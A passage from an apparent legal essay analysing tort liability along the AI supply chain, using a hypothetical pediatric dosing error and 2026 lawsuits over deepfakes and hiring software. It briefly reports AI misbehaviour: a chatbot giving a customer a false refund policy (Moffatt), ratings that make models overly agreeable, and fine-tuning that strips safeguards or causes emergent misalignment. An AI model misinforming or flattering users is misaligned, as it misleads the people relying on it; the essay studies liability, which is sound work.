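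The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997). School officials had written glowing references for a former colleague, allegedly knowing of complaints about his sexual conduct with students. The references went to a college placement office for use by future employers. Another district hired him, and a 13-year-old student alleged that he molested her. The court let her claim proceed even though she had never seen the references, because the district that hired him had allegedly relied on them.

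The child in the dosing case never saw the dataset either. The developer relied on the labels when it trained the model, and a wrong pediatric dose obviously endangers children. The vendor can reply that the nurse relied on a model's answer that the vendor didn't write, and that no sensible developer would trust thousands of labels without sampling them. The second reply is stronger because section 311 requires reasonable reliance. If the vendor had sold the labels as verified, though, relying on them would have been more reasonable.

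The court in *Randi W.* also distinguished silence from half-truths. It did not require the officials to volunteer what they knew, but once they chose to praise the man, they could not leave out facts that made the praise misleading. A vendor that sells the accurate collection of mostly pale-skin photographs without comment has stated nothing false. If the vendor knows about the imbalance and calls the collection "representative of the general population", section 311 fits well.

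### Whether the vendor knows the buyer's use

In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), a man paid an internet information broker to find out where a woman named Amy Boyer worked. The broker's subcontractor tricked Boyer into revealing it over the telephone. The information was accurate, and the man drove to her workplace, shot her dead and killed himself. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a broker must take reasonable care before it sells someone's personal information to a client, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable. It considered the duty especially important when the broker doesn't know the client or the client's purpose.

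*Remsburg* suggests that a seller's ignorance of its buyer's plans can sometimes be part of the fault, so such ignorance may not protect a data vendor. The analogy is closest for dangerous material. A company that sold detailed weapon instructions to an anonymous buyer could hardly defend itself by saying it had asked no questions. The analogy is weaker for ordinary medical records, because they don't point to a particular victim and most buyers want them for harmless reasons.

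In the dosing case, a vendor that knew the developer was building a clinical tool would have the weakest defense, because it could foresee both the reliance and the victims. A vendor that sold the records from a catalog and never asked how they would be used would be only slightly better off, because buyers of records of children's doses may well use them to calculate doses for children. If the developer had said it wanted the records only for billing research, the vendor could fairly argue that it had no reason to expect a nurse to depend on them.

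A vendor learns little by asking about intended uses when the buyer makes general-purpose models, since an honest buyer would answer that the model may be used for almost anything. The vendor should then assume that some uses will be clinical. It need not study those uses, but it can check the units in its data or disclose that nobody has checked them.

### Labelers and the companies that hire them

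If an employee of the labeling firm marked the wrong unit, the firm is liable for that employee's carelessness on the job even if its managers did everything right. But the vendor hired the firm as an independent contractor, and a business is ordinarily not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness. The vendor can still be liable for its own carelessness, for example if it chose a firm with no medical experience, kept control over how the work was done and used that control badly, or sold the records without looking at them.

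Many labelers work through online platforms that call them independent contractors, but courts decide whether they are employees mainly by looking at who controls the work. A platform looks like an employer if it assigns each task, times it, dictates the method and can drop a worker at will, while a radiologist who reads scans at home, at her own pace and using her own professional judgment, seems to be a contractor.

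Who wrote the labeling instructions is often more important than who employed the labeler. Suppose labelers mark the wrong unit in 2 percent of records through simple slips. In a set of 10,000 records, that is about 200 errors. If three people label each record and the majority wins, the error rate falls to

$$3(0.02)^2(0.98) + (0.02)^3 \approx 0.12\%,$$

or about 12 records, provided that their slips are independent. A labeling firm that skipped this well-known precaution might have trouble explaining why. But if the client's instructions told everyone to record syrups in milliliters when the source files used milligrams, all three labelers would agree on the wrong answer, and the fault would lie mainly with the client. The messages between them could decide the case. A labeler may have asked how to treat syrups and received no reply.

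The worker who clicked the wrong box can be personally liable, because an employer's liability does not replace the employee's. But such a worker is an unlikely defendant, since courts would expect only modest skill, few workers have $3 million, and many labelers live in countries where an American judgment is hard to enforce. California law also generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur by doing their jobs. The family would usually gain more from the worker's testimony about the instructions, the time allowed for each record and what happened when people raised problems than from suing the worker.

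### Ratings

Section 311 covers only false information, and a rating, unlike a unit label, often can't be false. Someone who honestly marks the more flattering of two answers as better has reported a preference. The user who gave ChatGPT a thumbs-up was also not advising OpenAI on anyone's safety. If such ratings make a model too agreeable, any carelessness lies in the developer's decision to reward popular answers.

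The answer changes when a company pays raters to judge facts. If it asks a pharmacist whether a dose is safe, and the pharmacist approves one that is ten times too high, that is the same kind of mistake as the one made by the labeler with the wrong unit. It therefore matters whether the question on the rater's screen was about opinion ("Which answer do you prefer?") or fact ("Is this answer medically correct?").

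A rating firm could also be careless regardless of whether any single rating is true. For example, it might promise licensed nurses but hire students, or ignore signs that some raters were clicking at random. Causation would still be hard to prove, because an expert would have to rebuild the reward model without the bad ratings and then retrain the main model.

### Data that nobody sold

Much training data does not come from a vendor. When a developer scrapes a web page that lists an outdated drug dose, the page's author has no agreement with the developer and probably never imagined that a model would learn from the page. An author who deliberately publishes a false dose is liable to the people it foreseeably hurts, but one who made an honest mistake years ago is a poor target for a lawsuit. The developer collected and selected the text, so the developer bears any duty to check it that a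 vendor would have had.

Even free public datasets have a maker. LAION, a German nonprofit, published a collection of more than 5 billion links to images with their captions, which companies used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. According to Courthouse News' *AI text-to-image generators being trained on images of child sexual abuse*, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse in the collection, or fewer than one in a million. The AI Incident Database reproduces a reply from LAION's chat server, whose writer said the group had tried to remove illegal material but could give "no guarantee" that none was left.

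Product liability probably doesn't apply to a nonprofit that gives its data away. A negligence claim is at least possible, because Section 311 is not limited to paid information and the references in *Randi W.* were free. But LAION had not promised that its data were clean. The reply helps a plaintiff more against the companies that used the collection, since anyone who read the reply knew that illegal images might remain. A company that built a commercial product on the collection also had more money than LAION to screen it.

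A developer that trains on text or images from its own model has no supplier to share the blame. If it uses another company's model, it has usually accepted terms that don't guarantee accuracy. It could still argue that the other company knew of a hidden flaw and didn't disclose it.

### What contracts can and cannot do

The businesses in the chain can decide by contract who among them bears a loss. In a warranty, the vendor promises that the data have certain qualities, such as correct units. A disclaimer withdraws such promises, often with the words "as is". A cap limits what one party can recover from the other, commonly to the contract price. An indemnity requires one party to cover what the other must pay to outsiders.

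Suppose the base-model developer paid $400,000 for the dosing records, under a contract that capped the vendor's liability at that price. The family wins $3 million and collects all of it from the developer. If the contract governs what the developer may claim back, the developer can recover at most $400,000 from the vendor and must absorb the other $2.6 million. If the family sues the vendor instead, the cap does not protect the vendor, because the child never agreed to it. Under the Restatement (Third), a seller's disclaimer likewise does not defeat a product liability claim for bodily injury. A small vendor can therefore owe far more to a stranger than to its own customer. A large indemnity from that vendor is also worth little unless the vendor has the money or insurance to pay it.

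Contracts still affect the victim's claim indirectly, as evidence. A clause stating that nobody has checked the units warns the developer and makes its failure to check look worse. A warranty that clinicians have verified the units helps the family prove that the vendor invited reliance.

*Brocklesby* shows how badly an indemnity can work. Before the trial, the government agreed to indemnify Jeppesen for whatever part of the judgment the jury based on the FAA's design of the approach. Both sides wanted to put specific questions to the jury, but the judge refused. *Spatial Products* (2008) notes that the jurors had heard claims for breach of warranty, negligence and strict liability. They returned a single total without explaining what it was based on. The government settled with the plaintiffs for $5 million, and in 1985 Jeppesen paid the remaining judgment of about $12.8 million plus interest.

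Five years later, Futey was still reading the trial transcript to work out what the jurors must have believed. He concluded that the FAA's missing path and a warning missing from Jeppesen's chart had both caused the crash, and he told the parties to bring in experts to compare their fault. An indemnity for harm "caused by the data" would lead to the same dispute, and with a language model the experts might never resolve it. The parties would do better to tie payment to something they can check afterward, such as whether the labels match the hospital's files.

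Companies can also try to shift losses to users. In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using its chatbot Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls it the first such case and notes that xAI is also defending suits in which victims blame the company. Even if xAI wins, a child whose photograph a stranger uploaded has not agreed to give up any claim.

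### Suits that blame the training data

In 2026 several groups of plaintiffs, all in cases about sexual images, began to blame the training set itself. They have sued the companies that trained the models, and the reported defendants include no data vendors or labelers. None of these cases had reached judgment by early December 2026.

The earliest suit began in January, when a woman sued xAI in federal court in California. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed and found the next day that Grok had turned it into a revealing bikini picture and posted it on X. In Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), her lawyers allege that OpenAI and Google filter sexual and abusive content out of the training data for their image generators and that xAI did not use the industry's standard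 methods. With such filtering, they allege, "the deepfakes would never have been created and posted to X".

The lawyers make the same claim about testing the model with outside experts and about blocking harmful prompts. These claims are compatible, since any of several precautions might have been enough. The claim about the data is probably the hardest to prove for a bikini picture, because a model could learn what a bikini looks like from ordinary beach photographs, which a filter for sexual content might leave in. In late September a federal judge refused to pause the women's proposed class action or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The ruling did not decide whether xAI was at fault.

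Three Tennessee teenagers brought another class action against xAI, and in July the suit gained two more plaintiffs and another defendant, Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion. According to Lieff Cabraser, one of their law firms, the plaintiffs accuse Stability AI of training early models on a dataset known to contain child sexual abuse material. They also allege that the company strengthened its restrictions in a later version, then removed them from the next because the restricted model was less popular. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that Stability AI had said it filtered sexual content from the training data for version 2, and that researchers found a more recent version produced a higher proportion of such content. Stability AI rejects any suggestion that safety is not a top priority and points to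 its "robust safeguards".

Comparing versions provides useful evidence, although a company usually changes more than the data between versions. The plaintiffs also have to show which version powered the app that a perpetrator used. If it was a recent version, abuse images in the early models' training data may have had nothing to do with the injury. One of the plaintiffs' own lawyers has said that a model able to make explicit deepfakes of adults would be equally able to make them of children. If so, removing only the abuse images would not have prevented the harm, and the plaintiffs have a stronger claim that the company failed to filter all sexual content.

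The most direct legal challenge to a dataset is a proposed class action that a survivor of childhood sexual abuse filed in San Jose on August 26. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse (Daily Journal, *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*, 2026) and that it recycles Grok's abusive outputs as new training data (Law360, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). She relies on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of certain sexual crimes sue for damages.

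Her theory has an advantage over the dosing claim because she would not need to trace an output to a training example. If xAI unlawfully used images of her abuse, she can argue that the use itself wronged her, whatever Grok later produced. But the crimes covered by the statute generally require knowledge, so carelessness in assembling a dataset would probably not be enough.

She also has to prove that the images were in the training data. Investigators identify known abuse images by their hashes, digital fingerprints that a computer can compare without anyone looking at the pictures. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* reports that her images have well-known hashes. It also reports that the plaintiffs infer that abuse images on X probably ended up in the training data, because Grok's terms allow training on posts. That inference is plausible but indirect.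 If xAI kept its training files, comparing their hashes with the known ones could provide much better evidence, and it would also show how easily the company could have checked before training.

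## Base-model developers, fine-tuners and deployers

In the suits over sexual images, the plaintiffs blame companies that both chose the training data and trained the models. When the fine-tuner and the deployer are separate companies, each can also add a fault, remove a safeguard or miss a mistake it should have caught.

### Manufacturing defect or design defect

If bad training data counts as a manufacturing defect, the base-model developer is liable for the resulting injuries even if it took every possible care. If it counts as a design defect, the plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. For example, if 1 in every 1,000 dosing records has the wrong unit and the developer checks 1,000 at random before training, it has a 37 percent chance of finding no errors. It would still have to pay if the bad data were a manufacturing defect, but if it were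 a design defect, the developer could argue that no reasonable company would have checked more.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) explains that whether inadequate training data is a design defect or a manufacturing defect depends on what counts as the product. On a broad view, the product includes the training process, so the choice of data is part of the design. On a narrow view, the product is only the finished weights and the operations that turn an input into an output, so the data is a material used in production, and substandard data resembles a factory fault. Herbosch thinks the better view may depend on the case, for instance on whether the developer or the deployer did most of the training. He favors calling inadequate data a manufacturing defect because the developer would then often be strictly liable, but he acknowledges that there is no established case law for this.

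Ramakrishnan doubts the manufacturing-defect label because a flaw in the weights affects every copy of the model, but the objection is not conclusive. When a drug company contaminates a whole batch, every bottle in it has a manufacturing defect, because the company meant to make something else. By the same reasoning, the mislabeled dosing records fit Herbosch's proposal well, since the developer wanted records with the right units. The skin photographs and the ratings that reward flattery don't fit, because the developer trained on exactly the data it had chosen.

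Text scraped from the web is harder to classify. A developer knows that some web pages contain errors and trains on them anyway, so one outdated dose may not depart from what it intended. A developer could also weaken the plaintiff's case by never writing down what its data should contain. Courts that adopted Herbosch's label would need to prevent this, perhaps by holding the developer to the accuracy its customers could reasonably expect.

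The design route has one advantage for plaintiffs in California. Under a standard jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, once the plaintiff shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But he argues that the word "design" fits a model poorly, because pretraining finds the weights by automated trial and error. A system prompt that tells the model to please its users is plausibly a design choice. If the complaint is that nobody tested the model before release, asking the jury about an alternative design makes little sense.

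This mismatch could hurt the negligence claim too. In a 1998 case over a Chevrolet Blazer, a California appeals court held that a jury could not find General Motors negligent in designing the vehicle after finding that the design was not defective. The family in the dosing case might therefore do better to base its negligence claim on the lack of data checks and tests, and say less about the model's design.

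### When a fine-tuner changes the model

A product liability claim against the base-model developer also requires the defect to have existed when the product left the developer's control. If a later owner altered the product and the alteration caused the injury, the manufacturer can raise the defense of substantial modification.

New York courts apply this defense strictly. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics company had cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine it had bought, so that it could mold beads onto a cord. A 17-year-old worker's hand went through the hole and was crushed. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, despite evidence that it knew the gate got in the way of this customer's work. The court later limited the defense in two ways. A manufacturer may still be liable if it purposely designed a guard to come off, as in a 1986 forklift case.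 It may also have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard, as the court held in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a meat grinder case. Courts in some other states, including New Jersey, give more weight to whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the change.

How well the defense works for a base-model developer depends on what the fine-tuner did. Suppose the base model almost never outputs a dose ten times too high, and the fine-tuner trains it on mislabeled records until it often does. The base-model developer should win the product liability claim, because its model was sound when it left the developer's control. Its defense to a negligence claim is weaker if the fine-tuning ran on its own servers. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer that offers its model this way may be careless if it fails to monitor how customers fine-tune it. One way to monitor would be to scan the uploaded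 records for impossible doses.

A second fine-tuner might use accurate records but weaken a safeguard. Suppose the base model refuses to give children's doses and refers users to a pharmacist, and the fine-tuner trains it to answer because clinics dislike the refusals. This resembles cutting a hole in the gate, so in New York the developer would probably defeat a design-defect claim. The forklift exception could apply if the developer had promoted its fine-tuning service as a way to switch off refusals.

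The comparison with the gate fails when the fine-tuner weakens a safeguard by accident. A person who cuts a hole in a gate knows they have done it, but the experiments on emergent misalignment showed that training on narrow data can change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. A base-model developer is more likely than its customers to know this, so the duty to warn in *Liriano* fits fine-tuning well. A useful warning would tell customers to repeat the safety tests after any further training.

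In the third situation, the fine-tuner exposes an existing flaw. The base model learned the wrong dose from the mislabeled records but seldom states exact doses, so it makes the tenfold error in only 1 in 1,000 answers. The fine-tuner trains it on accurate clinic records, which teach it to answer dosing questions directly, and the error rate rises to 20 in 1,000. The base-model developer will argue that the problem appeared only after someone else changed the model.

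An expert could test that argument by fine-tuning a corrected version of the base model on the same clinic records. If the corrected version also makes 20 errors, the fault lies in the fine-tuning. If it makes only 1, the fault was in the base model, and the defense should fail. A number in between would suggest that both contributed. But probably only the developer could build the corrected base model.

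The fine-tuner in this third situation may still be liable for failing to test its tool, but that failure does not ordinarily excuse the developer. Under section 452 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a third party's failure to prevent harm is not a superseding cause unless full responsibility for the danger has shifted to that party. A contract could help the developer show such a shift, but only if it was specific. A clause requiring the fine-tuner to check every pediatric dose against a reference would be much better evidence than one requiring it to test the model thoroughly.

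### Open release of model weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't monitor what others do with them or take them back, so a version with a dosing error remains on other people's computers. If the developer keeps the weights private, it can correct the error on its own servers for every customer.

Older law on recalls places fairly limited duties on the developer of an open model. Under the Restatement (Third), a seller that learns of a danger after the sale must warn about it if a reasonable seller would, which depends partly on whether the seller can identify and reach the people at risk. The seller generally has no duty to recall a product unless the government orders it to, though it can be liable if it starts a recall voluntarily and handles it carelessly. The developer of an open model may not know who downloaded it, but it can post a notice on the download page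 and release a corrected version. Because the developer can do little else after release, a court could reasonably expect it to do more testing beforehand.

Openness also varies in degree, which is why Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, prefer the term "open spectrum AI" to "open source AI". The degree could matter in a case about training data, because the fine-tuner could have searched the data for unit errors only if the developer published it along with the weights. With the weights alone, the fine-tuner could still test the model's answers.

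Ramakrishnan thinks product liability arguably applies when a company gives a model away to increase demand for something else it sells. He warns against extending it to releases with no commercial motive, because it could then reach a hobbyist who downloads the model, builds an app on it and posts the app online.

Negligence applies whether or not the developer charged anything. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that open models should not get special treatment, because generosity and public benefit do not excuse a lack of care. He compares such treatment to the discredited rule that once protected charities from lawsuits. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt non-commercial, fully open systems to encourage open development, while accepting that openness may increase misuse.

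Choi has the better argument about training data, because checking the data happens before release and takes the same work whether the weights are open or closed. An exemption might be defensible for what strangers do with a model after release. The case for leniency is strongest when someone removes safeguards that the developer installed. Ramakrishnan doubts that the victim should recover from the developer then, because such claims might make open development too expensive. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* raises a similar concern about efforts in several states to widen developers' liability for misuse or modification.

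### *T.H. v. Novartis* and systems built by others

Some systems get much of their behavior from a developer's model without containing any part of it. For example, a company might train its own model on another model's answers and copy its mistakes about doses of medicine for children. The strongest authority for holding the original developer liable is the Supreme Court of California's *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017).

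Novartis made Brethine, an asthma drug that doctors also prescribed to delay premature labor. It sold the rights in December 2001. Almost six years later, a pregnant woman took terbutaline, the generic version made by other companies. Her twins were later diagnosed with autism. They alleged that the drug had damaged their brains before birth and that Novartis should have put a warning on the label. Federal law requires generic manufacturers to copy the brand-name label exactly, and it blocks suits against them for failing to warn.

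The court let the twins' negligence claims against Novartis proceed. It held that a brand-name manufacturer's duty of care over its label extends to people who take the generic drug, and that selling the rights to the drug does not automatically end the manufacturer's liability. The court ruled before hearing any evidence, so it did not decide whether terbutaline caused the twins' condition.

According to Agneshwar and Wiesner (2018), foreseeability and control were central to the court's reasoning in *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp*. The court stressed that the brand-name company had "complete control" over the label and knew that generic manufacturers would have to repeat any omission. It also found that the company could foresee that the buyer of the rights would leave the label unchanged. By 2001, nearly half of all terbutaline prescriptions were for delaying labor, and a warning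 might have cost the buyer those sales.

The 4-3 decision remains unusual. One of the four judges in the majority was sitting temporarily (At the Lectern, *4-3 drug liability opinion might be a rehearing candidate*, 2017). The dissent warned of "liability in perpetuity" (Citeline, *Brand-Name Drug Makers' Duty To Warn Extends After Product Sale*). Agneshwar and Wiesner, of the law firm Arnold & Porter, argue that a company that has sold a drug can no longer change its label and should be able to assume that its successor will obey the law. They also object that the court gave no guidance on when an old omission becomes too remote to be a proximate cause.

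Most courts have refused to hold brand-name companies liable for injuries from generic drugs. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in *Strayhorn v. Wyeth* (2013), as did West Virginia's highest court in 2018. Massachusetts's highest court allowed such claims that year, but only for recklessness. Federal trial courts in Minnesota, Maryland and Vermont have ruled for companies that had sold off a product line before the injury.

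A base-model developer has less control than Novartis did. No law makes another company copy its model's answers, and that company can check them, correct them or use a different source. The victim can also sue that company, whereas the twins had no warning claim against the generic manufacturers. The court extended Novartis's duty mainly because federal rules forced the copying. Without such rules, a court would be less likely to extend the duty to a base-model developer, especially outside California.

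*T.H.* could matter more for what a developer publishes about its model. The twins relied partly on section 311, which covers carelessly supplying false information. A developer that published a dosing dataset and falsely said its units were verified could therefore face the same claim as a data vendor, even if another company built the model that hurt someone.

When a fine-tuned model contains the developer's own weights, the victim doesn't need *T.H.*, because the maker of a defective part is liable under the ordinary rule. The decision is still useful when the victim sues after the developer has stopped supporting the model. Under California law, ending support in 2026 would not automatically protect a developer from a suit in 2032 over a flaw that was there when it released the weights.

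### What a deployer should do

According to Herbosch, deployers usually face only negligence claims, and the care they owe depends on what they know. He thinks a doctor with relevant experience who has been thoroughly warned about the limits of the simple classification tool they use should bear something close to strict liability for relying on a wrong result. He would expect less of someone using a system too complex for anyone to make a fully informed choice.

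A deployer should test a system for its own use, because earlier tests may have covered a different one. The fine-tuner in the dosing case might have tested its tool on adult doses, or on a syrup of a different strength. The clinic can check the tool inexpensively against past prescriptions in its files, whose doses a pharmacist has already approved. If the tool gives the tenfold dose 5 times in 1,000, a test on 500 prescriptions has a 92 percent chance of revealing the error. The clinic should repeat the test when the developer updates the model.

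Many deployers rely on a professional to catch mistakes, which works only if the professional is paying attention. Suppose nurses ask the tool 20,000 questions a year and get 100 answers that give ten times the correct dose. If the nurses catch 90 percent of these errors, 10 reach children, but if they catch only 60 percent, 40 do. Herbosch describes "alert fatigue", in which people who must constantly override warnings stop noticing the ones that matter, and notes that humans are bad at supervising repetitive work. He therefore suggests relaxing the standard for people who oversee routine tasks.

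That is fair to the nurse but should not excuse the clinic, which decides how many answers each nurse has to check and how quickly. A rule that every answer needs human approval is weak evidence of care if nobody has measured how many errors the nurses catch. An automatic block on any dose above the safe maximum for the child's weight would probably prevent a tenfold dose better than another warning would.

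Using an imperfect tool isn't careless in itself. Herbosch notes that negligence law might require a deployer to use AI where it clearly outperforms people. If the clinic's nurses made the same error 8 times in 1,000 without the tool, adopting a tool that makes it 5 times could be the careful choice. But if a nurse reports a tenfold dose in March and the clinic leaves the tool unchanged, a child hurt by the same mistake in June has a much stronger claim, because the clinic already knew about it.

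### *Moffatt*, *Mobley* and blaming the software

A deployer can't avoid responsibility for its system by treating it as a separate entity. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days after his ticket was issued, but a page linked in the answer said the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded the man 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

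The airline also argued that he could have found the right answer elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. Nobody had to find out how the chatbot produced its answer, which made the claim far simpler than one against a data vendor. The decision does not bind other courts, and the loss was small and purely financial. Still, a clinic whose chatbot gave a parent the wrong dose would have trouble defending itself by pointing to a correct leaflet on its website.

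Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants, and in *Mobley v. Workday* it argues that those employers made the decisions. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, recounts that Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none, often receiving a rejection within minutes. He sued Workday in 2023 and did not name any employer as a defendant. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), he alleged that Workday's tools reflect employers' biases and rely on "biased training data".

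Federal discrimination laws cover employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday, but let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent and that its tools had a discriminatory effect. She reasoned that the software allegedly took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically. She rejected his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)).

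One objection is that an agent must be subject to its principal's control, and employers can't see how Workday's software reaches its results. Chang answers that employers keep enough control because they can switch features off, audit the results and overrule them. On this approach, a company that supplies a database but no system for scoring applicants would not be an agent. A vendor that sold only training data would presumably not be one either.

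In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants to bring an age discrimination claim together. In June 2026 the court refused to dismiss claims under California law, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. In two filings on November 10, Workday opposed a class action and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue. It argues that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each employer chose its own settings. It also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, and no court has found that the software discriminated.

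*Mobley* doesn't apply directly to the dosing case, because its agent theory comes from the wording of discrimination statutes. An injured child doesn't need that theory to sue the fine-tuner, which is liable for its own carelessness. Lin's treatment of delegation is still useful, because it shows that a company whose tool helps make a decision can't assume its customer's formal authority over that decision will end the case against it.

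### When the nurse's or clinic's mistake excuses the others

In the dosing case, the labeling firm, the data vendor, the base-model developer and the fine-tuner will all argue that the nurse should have noticed a dose ten times too high. An ordinary oversight by the nurse will rarely excuse them. Professionals foreseeably miss errors, and a dosing tool is dangerous because nurses may trust it. Herbosch also expects a deployer's negligence to do little to free developers from liability, and he adds that such a defense would encourage them to build systems that shift blame to the user.

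The outcome may differ if someone at the clinic actually knew of the danger. In *McLaughlin v. Mine Safety Appliances* (1962), a nurse trying to warm a six-year-old girl who had nearly drowned put chemical heating blocks directly against her skin and burned her badly. The manufacturer's instructions to wrap the blocks were on the carton, but a firefighter had taken the blocks out before handing them over. There was evidence that the manufacturer had taught the fire department about the danger. New York's highest court ordered a new trial because, if the firefighter knew the blocks needed wrapping and didn't tell the nurse, his negligence would relieve the manufacturer of liability.

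The same reasoning could protect the fine-tuner if it had warned the clinic's manager that the tool gave tenfold doses for this syrup and asked the clinic to switch off pediatric answers, and the manager had ignored the message. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would not be enough. The upstream companies that gave no warning would have a weaker claim to this protection, though they could still argue that the manager's decision to ignore a known danger was extraordinary.

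The nurse's knowledge matters in a similar way. If she recognized that the dose was ten times too high and gave it anyway, a court would probably treat her act as a superseding cause. If she suspected an error, asked the tool again and accepted the same answer, the companies would remain exposed to liability, because the repeated wrong answer had defeated the human check they were relying on. If the tool gave the right dose and she misread it, the faulty records did not cause the injury.

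## Dividing the damages among several defendants

The nurse's oversight would rarely excuse the companies earlier in the chain, so a jury in the dosing case could find everyone in the chain liable. It would then assign each defendant a percentage of the responsibility. Suppose the damages are $3 million and the jury assigns 10 percent ($300,000) to the data vendor, 5 percent ($150,000) to the labeling firm, 20 percent ($600,000) to the base-model developer, 30 percent ($900,000) to the fine-tuner and 35 percent ($1.05 million) to the clinic, which answers for its nurse. How much the child receives depends on the state and on which defendants can pay.

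### What the jury weighs

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, jurors consider the nature of each party's conduct, including whether the party knew of the risk, was indifferent to it or meant to do harm, and how strongly that conduct is connected to the injury. They have no formula for turning these factors into percentages. A jury might assign the clinic its 35 percent because a tenfold dose should have been obvious to a nurse, and the labeling firm its 5 percent because it made an honest mistake. Another jury could reasonably reverse the two shares, since the firm's only job was to get the units right.

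Yao takes more specific questions from older cases about people who work together: who controlled the means, who relied on whose expertise, and when someone departed from the shared task. In the dosing case, both sides can use the second question. The nurse relied on a tool built for dosing, but patients also rely on nurses to recognize a dangerous dose.

Percentages apply only to harm the defendants caused together. If the child already had some hearing loss and the overdose made it worse, the court would first separate out the old loss, and the defendants would pay only for the worsening. The court could not divide a single new injury in this way.

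### When a defendant can't pay

Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole award from any one liable defendant, while under several liability each defendant pays only its own share. According to Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable*, joint and several liability was once the rule in every state, and fifteen jurisdictions still have it in its pure form. The law firm gives the usual justification that leaving an innocent victim unpaid is less fair than overcharging a slightly responsible defendant who has the money.

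Plaintiffs originally had to prove each defendant's share of the damages. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, recounts how courts shifted that burden to defendants during the twentieth century, so that a defendant who couldn't prove its own share became liable for all the damages. A data vendor would struggle to prove its share because training mixes its records with everyone else's.

Now suppose the labeling firm and the fine-tuner are insolvent and uninsured. Their shares total 35 percent, or $1.05 million. Under several liability, the child collects $1.95 million from the other three defendants and never receives the rest. Under joint and several liability, the child collects the full $3 million and could demand all of it from the vendor, which the jury found only 10 percent responsible.

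In *State Farm Ins. Co. v. Premier Manufactured Systems, Inc.* (2007), the Arizona Supreme Court held that the state's 1987 abolition of joint and several liability applied to product liability claims too. State Farm had paid a policyholder more than $19,000 for water damage, which it blamed on a defective canister in a home filtration system. The canister's maker had gone out of business without insurance, so State Farm sought the whole sum from Premier, which had assembled and sold the system. Claims Journal (2007) reports that State Farm argued that fault cannot be allocated in a product liability case and that splitting the award defeats a victim's right to sue the entire distribution chain. State Farm recovered only Premier's 25 percent share.

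A California appeals court had decided the opposite in *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), holding that companies in the same product's chain of distribution remain jointly liable for all the harm from a defect. So in California, classifying a model or dataset as a product could also determine who bears an insolvent supplier's share of the damages.

### Mixed systems

Many states have adopted something between the two pure rules, which Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* calls modified joint and several liability. One version sets a threshold, as in Texas, where a defendant pays only its own share unless it bears roughly half or more of the responsibility. Nobody in the dosing case reaches that level, so the child again collects $1.95 million. This will often happen in AI cases, because each company is less likely to reach half when more of them share the blame.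 A lower threshold can change the result. Texas used 15 percent in toxic chemical cases until 2003, according to the American Tort Reform Association's *Joint and Several Liability Reform*. At that level, the developer and the clinic would each be liable for the full $3 million.

Another version, used in California negligence cases, keeps joint liability for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but not for pain and suffering. If $2 million of the award were for economic losses, the child would collect all of that and 65 percent of the remaining $1 million, for a total of $2.65 million.

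Some states instead spread the missing shares among the solvent defendants in proportion to their own shares. The developer then pays

$$\$3{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{20}{10 + 20 + 35} \approx \$923{,}000.$$

In the table's middle row, the family collects all of its damages from the developer, which then recovers what it can from the vendor and the clinic.

| Rule | Child receives | Vendor pays | Developer pays | Clinic pays |
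|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $1.95 million | $300,000 | $600,000 | $1.05 million |
| Joint and several liability | $3 million | $300,000 | $1.65 million | $1.05 million |
| Missing shares spread by percentage | $3 million | about $462,000 | about $923,000 | about $1.62 million |

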